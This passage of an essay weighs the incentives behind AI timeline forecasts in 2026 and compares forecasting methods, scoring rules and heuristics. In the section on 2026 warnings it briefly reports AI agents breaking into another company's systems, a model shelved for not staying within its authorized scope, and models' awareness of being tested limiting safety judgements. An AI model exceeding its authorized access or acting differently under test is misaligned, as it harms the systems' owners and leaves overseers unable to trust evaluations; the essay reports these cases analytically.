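When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accused its authors of motivated reasoning, since they stood to profit from faster AI. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Donors would probably stop giving if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The second commenter thought the incentive might even be stronger at MIRI, because its staff would find it harder to use their skills elsewhere.

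Other readers disputed that comparison. One gave the starting salary for a safety researcher at OpenAI as $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back to industry, while a founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire. Someone else replied that MIRI's salaries were still very high for research outside the AI industry, and that giving up an industry salary was a sacrifice only for people who could get one. These are fair points, but they don't establish how much the money affected anyone's beliefs.

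Yudkowsky said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He had already redirected MIRI twice. It started out trying to build AI as fast as possible, and in 2001 he told its main funder that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. This record is good evidence that he could change his plans without losing his job, but weaker evidence that he could abandon the belief that AI is dangerous, because he became more pessimistic both times.

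One of Mechanize's founders similarly answered that he had been arguing against AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any intention of starting an AI company, and that he thought friends influenced people far more than money did. A reader pointed out that people who deceive themselves will often make sacrifices to keep their story consistent, so a willingness to make them doesn't rule out bias. The founder may still be right about friends. Spamann's law students, for example, favoured their assigned side when they had no money at stake.

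The commenters disagreed about how large the incentives were. One thought an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company because it would attract talented staff, which would mean the two men were turning down a fortune. Others considered the figure close to nonsense. A reader who admired the essay complained that only one comment had so far dealt with its substance. Anyone can read Yudkowsky and Soares's book to check whether they make claims that evidence could refute.

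### What the 2026 warnings cost

Most heads of AI companies have an interest in saying that powerful AI is close. They seem to have less interest in adding that it is too dangerous to build at the current speed, but several of them said so in 2026. We can get some idea of whether they meant it by looking at what each of them lost or risked by saying it.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety and speed, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic promised to do only the first on its own. Letting evaluators in reduces a company's privacy somewhat but doesn't slow anything down, and Anthropic released Claude Opus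 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his proposal.

Those who endorsed the call gave up even less. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes, didn't back any specific policy. Demis Hassabis may have given up more. According to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August to focus on AGI and its governance.

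Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that its product could threaten humanity. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that about 80 of the 261 pages in its main body dealt with risks, compared with 38 of 277 in the earlier prospectus from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue over what a prospectus leaves out, so omitting the warnings might have cost Anthropic more than including them.

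In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and might postpone it further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic risked falling behind.

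Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical that Anthropic's delay is a sacrifice. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when the delay can end. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it made public on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. The delay also gives Anthropic time to protect the new model from theft, which even a company with no interest in public safety might want.

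The share price doesn't show the cost either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Investors' reaction to the delay can't be separated from those purchases.

In September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving it must have cost some revenue, but OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and releasing a model that might do the same could have cost much more. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

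Some employees took larger personal risks. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he couldn't have counted on that.

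The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) doubts that Coxon sacrificed much, since warning about AI has become "a route to celebrity and political influence". This is possible, but fame is an uncertain reward, and anyone who stayed could get valuable shares. The article's request that Coxon specify which decisions endangered people is better justified. His resignation is good evidence that he was worried, but outsiders would need those details to judge whether he was right to be.

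In July, employees had also published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is usually a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and each signer's risk falls as more colleagues sign, because a company can't easily dismiss them all.

### Marketing, capture or sincerity

Critics had suspected Anthropic's motives long before the essays. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets the rules it wants from the government meant to restrain it. By August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks was comparing the proposed oversight to the queue at a motor vehicle office.

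The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies this argument to Anthropic, which can afford legal and audit costs that would ruin a smaller company.

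Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier, and the law he proposed in November would apply only to frontier developers. That would protect most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic.

A company's private lobbying is a better test. According to Tech Trenches, *Politico* reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, the government would have needed a judge's order to stop a model, and could have sought one only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. A company hoping to burden its rivals with regulation would presumably have asked for a stricter bill.

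The draft fits better with The Tribune's suspicion that Amodei might be trying to pre-empt tougher regulation. But in his November essay, he called for compulsory testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. He also wanted states to be free to go further than federal law. Either Anthropic changed its position or it was asking for different things in public and in private. The next bill it supports should make it easier to tell which.

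Under the marketing explanation, companies can benefit from warnings even if no law is passed. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, and people who distrust optimistic predictions may take grim ones seriously. Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for caution. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and the prospectus states a belief that the market will reward trustworthy AI.

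Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that the warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic describes its releases as "continuous and overlapping", and a company that launches something every month or two can't easily publish an essay more than a few weeks from a launch.

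Others think the fear is genuine. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering companies to conclude that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". An employee of a leading AI company made an argument in an online discussion that is easier to check. If talk of extinction were an underhanded way to attract business, the least scrupulous companies should use it most, yet Meta rarely mentioned it. The employee also said that executives usually talk less about extinction as commercial pressure grows. Amodei was still talking about it around the time of his company's stock-market debut.

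The most believable reading is that Amodei is sincerely worried and also wants Anthropic to win. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger measures, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. He also finds that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that AI companies promised. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it won't slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. Amodei, in his essay, calls full automation of that work "dangerous and ill-advised". Someone who feared the technology and also feared losing the race could believe both.

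Sincerity is still only modest evidence for a short timeline. A company that expected AGI in 2050 would have little reason to delay a model by six weeks now, so the delay suggests that Amodei sincerely thinks powerful AI is close. But people who think so are much more likely to found AI companies, so anyone who knew his job could already have guessed his opinion.

### What each group stands to gain

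The table lists plausible motives for each group, inferred from people's work. Many individuals will have other motives or stronger reasons to be accurate.

| Group | Stake in short timelines | Stake in long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory heads | Easier fundraising and recruitment; more influence over governments | Less pressure for strict rules; no early deadline to miss |
| Staff | More valuable shares; a sense of doing historic work | Less guilt about possible harm; longer careers |
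| Investors | Higher prices for AI companies they own | Profits from betting against AI shares; safer investments in firms that AI might replace |
| Academic critics | Grants and attention for urgent research | A reputation for sobriety; sales of sceptical books; lasting value for their expertise |
| Safety organizations | More donations and political attention | More time for their research to succeed; less risk of looking like false prophets |
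| Journalists | Dramatic stories about jobs and extinction | Stories that expose hype or a financial bubble |

Every group has incentives on both sides, so anyone can accuse any speaker of bias by citing only the incentives on one side. The incentives don't necessarily cancel out. A laboratory head with billions of dollars in shares probably has a larger stake in short timelines than a professor has in selling a sceptical book. But nobody seems to have done the survey Alexander suggested, so it's hard to say which way incentives push the debate as a whole.

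The accusers belong in the table too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Brivael Le Pogam, who warned that Amodei's rules would let established companies shut out newcomers, co-founded an AI video start-up. Their interests don't make them wrong about regulation, just as Amodei's don't make him wrong about AI.

### After every side has been discounted

An author's incentives matter least when other people can check the evidence. The American Conservative points out, for example, that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. This is a good reason not to take his word about AI, but his argument about the most important century consists largely of arithmetic and stated guesses. A reader can replace any guess that looks self-serving and redo the calculation.

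METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic still counts as evidence too, though the redactions weaken it. METR attributed most of the gain to AI that assists researchers rather than AI that works alone. A company promoting automated research would want a more exciting result, so its incentives give less reason to doubt this one.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating but still called it legitimate to worry that superintelligence might escape human control. Anthropic admitted to investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. Neither admission gives a timeline, but both make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as one side's invention.

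Excluding the company heads' forecasts doesn't imply that AGI is far off either. Lifland and his colleagues don't work for an AI company and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although their forecast relies heavily on METR's report about Anthropic. Someone who also excluded their forecast would be left with the later medians from Metaculus, Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Those forecasters have reputations to protect too, but investors aren't paying them to predict that AGI is close.

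## Heuristics compared with probabilistic forecasting

Anyone can check a probabilistic forecast once its date has passed. Judgments such as "this claim is extraordinary" or "the speaker was paid to make it" are harder to check because they don't commit anyone to a date. Forecasters who state probabilities should therefore be able to show whether they do better than people who rely on heuristics. With AI they can do this only in part, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and they have had to test themselves on smaller, nearer-term questions.

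### Four ways to produce a number

The simplest method is to ask experts. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that the expected wait shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

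A second method is to pay selected people to reason carefully. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones, as Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on distant questions they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought if forecasters expect others to think carefully, but it also rewards anyone who guesses the conventional answer.

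Open platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter and revise a forecast. Ord reproduces a graph from 80,000 Hours in which Metaculus users' expected wait for AGI falls from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The users have responded to events, but a forecast that changes so much can't have been very reliable at the start.

The fourth method is to extrapolate a trend with a model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early example, usually called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model by comparing the task with biological processes. Her anchors included the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then estimated when someone could afford a training run that large,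 given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

If *C* is the largest affordable run today, *R* is the run required and effective computation doubles every *D* years, the wait is

$$t=D\log_2\frac{R}{C}$$

The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. If computation doubled every year, choosing one over the other would move the date by about 56 years. Cotra divided her confidence among several anchors and arrived at a median of about 2050.

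Forecasters now more often extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems and estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project considers the trend in time horizons flawed but still the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. The same formula applies, with time horizons in place of computation.

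Suppose the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time take a person one hour, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. The table shows how long it would take for that task length to reach one or three years of work.

| Time for the horizon to double | Wait if one work-year is enough | Wait if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 4.5 months | 4.1 years | 4.7 years |
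| 4 months | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His actual forecast, mid-2028, was earlier than anything in the table because the AI Futures model also allows for AI speeding up its own development.

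### Scoring a probability

The two most common scores both compare a stated probability *p* with what happened. Let *o* be 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared error, and the logarithmic score depends on the probability given to the actual outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=(p-o)^2\qquad \text{Log}=-\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Lower scores are better on both measures, and on average people score best by stating what they really believe. The accuracy prize in the debating study used another form of the Brier score.

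The Brier and logarithmic scores differ greatly in how they penalize a forecast of 0% for an unlikely event. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, always saying 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.0100, and correctly saying 1% gives 0.0099. It would take about 1,600 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1% has an average penalty of about 0.056, while one who says 0% has no penalty until the event first happens and then receives an infinite one.

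The Brier score is a poor way of identifying who understands rare disasters, because it penalises people who always predict that nothing will happen only lightly. The logarithmic score separates these two groups, but only after a disaster occurs. It can also be too harsh, since a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens would outweigh years of good judgement. Forecasters commonly avoid this by never giving a probability below some small figure such as 0.1%.

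### What the tournament got right and wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
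| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on every test. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

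A likelihood ratio also favours the experts. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But this treats the four results as independent, and all of them probably reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Counting them as a single surprise of average size reduces the ratio to about 2.8 to 1.

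Across the full set of questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Always expecting new technology to disappoint would have worked well for hydrogen but badly for AI.

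In this test, individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, didn't beat simple algorithms that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can't have predicted the jump in AI scores, so its good record must come from other questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

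Forecasts of when AI will arrive are harder to judge. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while nine AI experts gave 2046. "Advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level coding problems and quickly learn an Atari game. In a survey after the tournament that defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

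Hadshar also reports inconsistent forecasts. The experts' median forecast was a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. If every expert had been consistent, the medians would have been too, so at least some experts gave numbers without comparing them. The survey didn't reward accuracy, which may have made them careless.

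The tournament was meant to help people with opposing views persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's opinion. Short-run accuracy was also practically uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks, so we cannot settle the disagreement by checking who did better on the early questions.

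One of the next questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### Later panels and a scenario graded by its authors

The institute's newer panel can track how the same people's views change. In 2026, its experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, compared with 2046 from the tournament's AI experts. The later date doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious, because the panel's test of AGI is considerably harder than the tournament's, which involved passing a Turing test and playing an Atari game. The panel's figure also counts only scenarios in which AGI arrives before 2100. Nobody will be able to score either forecast for a long time.

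The AI Futures Project has graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025 and concluded that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continues, it says, an Automated Coder will arrive in 2028. The scenario was published in April 2025 and had AI reach superhuman coding 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the speed, 23 months become about 35, which gives March 2028.

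A listener who remembers only that "they said this before and were wrong" loses this information. The scenario was too fast, but a forecast of no change would have had a pace of zero. Grading a scenario's pace is still a weaker test than scoring probabilities. The forecasters chose which predictions to grade and graded them themselves. An average pace over a year of ordinary progress also doesn't show whether AI will later accelerate its own development, the part of the scenario that most people doubt.

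### When fewer cues predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career arguing that short rules can be more accurate than fuller models, even when information costs nothing. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a rule called take-the-best for choosing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule ranks the available cues by how often each has given the right answer:

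$$v=\frac{\text{correct inferences using the cue}}{\text{all inferences the cue allows}}$$

A person using the take-the-best heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger checks the best cue first. If only one city has a football team in the top league, they choose that city and stop. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, they move to the next cue. Another rule, called tallying, counts the cues for and against and gives them equal weight.

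Researchers tested both rules on 20 data sets against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best weight for each cue. Regression fitted the cases it had already seen more closely, but both rules predicted new ones better. Take-the-best was the most accurate, although it used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other methods. Gigerenzer's group had asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result beforehand, and none guessed that the simple rule would be the most accurate.

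Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain why this can happen by dividing a model's error into parts:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

A forecasting method can err by leaving out something that matters (bias) or by reacting too strongly to the particular cases in its sample (variance). Ignoring noise, its expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. If a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, its error is 10, while a fuller model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 has an error of 17. Four times as much data would typically cut each variance to a quarter, which would lower the simple rule's error to 9.25 and the fuller model's to 5.

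Simple rules do best when data are scarce. Early research found that tallying succeeded when the outcome was hard to predict, there were at most ten cases per cue, and the cues overlapped.

Experienced managers at an airline and a clothing company treated a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. This rule correctly classified 77% of the airline's customers and 83% of the clothing company's, compared with 74% and 75% for a complex statistical model.

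Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with a rule that simply repeated the previous week's official figure. Over eight years, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. Google's engineers had trained their model on winter epidemics, so it missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread in summer, while the simple rule was never more than about a week behind.

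*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) makes the broadest claim for simple methods. It reviews 97 comparisons from 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. Green and Armstrong searched for evidence against their view and asked other researchers to send some, which makes the result more credible.

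They call their estimates crude, though, and they use "simple" in an unusual way. A method is simple if the people who use the forecast can understand and explain it, however many variables it contains, so they count Bayes' rule as complex. They also decided for themselves which methods were simple. Since their review, machine learning has done much better in competitions of the kind they relied on. A hybrid of a neural network and a traditional method won one in 2018, and machine-learning methods dominated another in 2020 that used Walmart sales data.

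In an exchange published as Brighton and Fenton-O'Creevy (2019), even Brighton said he wasn't entirely convinced by broad claims for simple models, because the result depends on the problem and on which complex models they are compared with. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary on a companion article to Green and Armstrong's, similarly warns against applying any forecasting rule automatically.

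### Is AI's arrival that kind of problem?

AI's arrival seems like an ideal case for simple rules. It is hard to predict, possible cues far outnumber past cases, and cues such as benchmark scores, investment and experts' opinions overlap. An elaborate model fitted to so little data would risk high variance.

But the studies that support using simple rules don't show which rule to choose. "Nothing much will change" and "the trend will continue" are both simple, but the first implies that AI won't automate research at all, and the second that it may do so in a few years. A flu forecaster can try both rules for a few months and keep the one that works. With AGI, nobody can calculate the validity of any cue, because that requires past cases in which AGI arrived, and there are none.

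The rule of predicting no change can do more harm when it fails in some fields than in others. A forecaster who assumes that this week's flu figure will match last week's finds out within days if that is wrong, and loses little. Someone who predicts each year that AI won't transform anything will be wrong only once, but may find out too late to prepare.

Daniel Kahneman was known for finding faults in human judgement and Gary Klein for studying its successes, but they agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the reliability of expert judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Armstrong and Sotala doubted experts' dates for AGI on much the same grounds.

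Professional forecasters face the same problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for the outcome are hard to find. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled quickly.

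People can still use short rules for questions that have many precedents and are answered quickly, such as whether next quarter's leading model will beat this quarter's on a coding test. On such questions, a forecaster should have a reason for departing from the rule that "the trend will continue."

### Are the probabilities worth stating?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probability estimates of AI's risk to human existence are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters cannot base these estimates on the frequency of past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. They also lack a theory like the physics that astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to think that expressing it as a percentage makes it more reliable.

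Skeptics of probabilistic forecasting have a good deal of evidence on their side. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a gap of about eightfold that remained after months of argument. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because it would take a great many similar questions to find out whether someone who says 1% should have said 0.1%.

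The objection is weaker against forecasts of timelines than against forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can compare AGI with other ambitious technologies and use trends in what AI can do. Davidson's wide ranges show how little this evidence settles, though. Policymakers also act on implicit probabilities even when they decline to state any. If a precaution is worth taking above a 2% chance of disaster, a government that rejects it is acting as though the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather choose policies that make sense across a wide range of opinions. That is sensible when such policies exist, but it would be hard to show that pausing development, for example, makes sense on every estimate.

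Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in a 2024 essay. He argued that a number is a convenient way to say how likely someone thinks an event is, and that it doesn't have to convey how much they know. For example, the right probability of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin bent in an unknown direction, even though we know more about the fair coin.

We should respond to evidence differently for a fair coin and a bent coin whose bias we don't know. After seeing one head, we should still expect the fair coin to land heads half the time. If we began by thinking every possible bias in the bent coin equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession now gives it a two-in-three chance of landing heads on the next flip. A timeline forecast is more like the bent coin, because new evidence should change it. Someone who says "50% by 2035" would help listeners by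 also saying what might change that figure, and by how much.

Alexander also pointed out that good forecasters have shown they can give well-calibrated probabilities for events that happen only once. When they give a 70% chance to each of many different events, such as elections and treaties, about 70% of those events occur. This is a strong reply to the view that probabilities are meaningless without frequencies. It doesn't establish that the same forecasters are reliable about AGI, especially since accuracy on the tournament's early questions had little to do with beliefs about the long run.

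### Models with respectable answers

In "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the biological anchors model made a guess look like a calculation. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that evolution and computers use computation so differently that the comparison was nearly uninformative. Cotra's result was also about thirty years away, a traditional distance for AI forecasts. He suspected that modellers, with so many inputs to choose, could drift towards an answer that sounded reasonable without intending to.

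The forecast from Cotra's model can change substantially with its inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute kept her estimates of how much computation was needed but replaced some of her other inputs with values based on superforecasters' predictions. This lowered the estimated chance that someone could afford the computation by 2050 from about 46% to 20%, and moved the median date for transformative AI to around 2080.

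Someone could exploit this sensitivity to get a date they preferred, but that isn't evidence that Cotra did. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, which sounded less respectable. She had also published her inputs, so critics could replace them. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he valued the report more for roughly bounding the date than for its exact median. That is a fair defence of Cotra's work, but it implies that the estimate is much less precise than readers are likely to assume from a graph with a year marked on it.

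Writing about forecasting outside AI, Green and Armstrong point out that forecasters can easily develop a complex method to support whatever a client already plans to do, and that people tend to be impressed by what they can't understand. In one experiment they describe, readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research summary more highly when it contained an irrelevant equation.

As a precaution, modellers can fix their inputs before seeing the forecast date. They can also let people who expect a different date choose some of the inputs, as the institute's exercise in effect did. If the date then moves by thirty years, readers at least learn how much it depended on the modeller's choices.

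### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks it is sensible to stop choosing between short and long timelines. He argues that anyone confident of a narrow range of years must believe that almost none of the equally well-informed people who disagree see the matter more clearly. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each is right about half the time.

He also finds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In every forecast he takes from a summary by Epoch AI, the chance of transformative AI takes at least 50 years to rise from 10% to 90%. He suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines, would be a reasonable approach.

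A mixture of differing forecasts is wider than those forecasts are on average, because its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, an equally weighted mixture has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of about 11 years.

A broad forecast changes what people should plan for. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so he wants governments to prepare for that while others start projects that take a decade to produce results. He divides Kokotajlo's pre-November forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If planners prepared only for the most likely term, there would be a nearly two-thirds chance that transformative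 AI arrived in a different one.

Ord also worries that people misread forecasts that give a single year. A forecaster who says 2030 may mean an even chance of arrival by then, but listeners start complaining if the technology hasn't arrived by 1 January 2031. He expects something like this to happen to *AI 2027*, because so many reporters treated its scenario as a firm prediction.

A forecast can be too broad. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over a hundred years gives each year only 1%. If a forecaster had good reason to give the correct year 10%, their logarithmic score would be better by 2.3. Disagreement among forecasters is also a reason for doubt only to the extent that they formed their opinions independently and are well informed. METR's November report led several forecasters to revise their forecasts at the same time, and someone who had adopted Ord's distribution in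 the spring should have revised theirs too. A broad distribution is a good starting point for people without private evidence, but they still need to follow the public evidence.

Officials also aren't free to choose whichever year they like. Ord compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

### The short rules inside the models

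People who build a formal model still have to decide where to start, which trend to follow and whom to believe, and they usually decide by rules of thumb. Davidson, for example, had to judge which past technologies resembled AGI before he could calculate anything. Someone who says AGI is "just another overhyped technology" makes the same kind of judgement without writing down the resulting prior.

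The choice of trend matters at least as much. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues describe a rule of assuming that the latest trend will continue (*Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*). Extending METR's recent doubling time is much the same. Green and Armstrong recommend damping a trend (letting it slow down) when its future is uncertain. The AI Futures forecasters think METR's trend could speed up instead, as AI takes over more of the research.

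Suppose again that the horizon must double 11 times and that the first doubling takes 4 months. The total is 44 months at a steady pace, 74 months if each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, and 27 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before.

The accelerating curve has another peculiarity. Even infinitely many doublings would take only

$$4+3.6+3.24+\dots=\frac{4}{1-0.9}=40\text{ months}$$

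On the accelerating curve, AI would be able to complete even a task of unlimited length in under three and a half years. Tripling the required horizon would add only about 2 months on this curve, compared with about 6 at a steady pace. In 2025, a critic writing as titotal similarly objected that the *AI 2027* model's forecast depended so heavily on the choice of curve that measurements of current AI hardly affected it.

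One rule for choosing whom to believe is to take the median of a group's forecasts. This resembles Gigerenzer's tallying because everyone counts equally, whatever their record. The median worked well in the tournament, and Green and Armstrong found that elaborate weightings seldom beat a simple average. But someone still has to decide who belongs in the group and how to combine their forecasts. For example, if one group estimates 1% and another 9%, averaging the probabilities gives 5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%.

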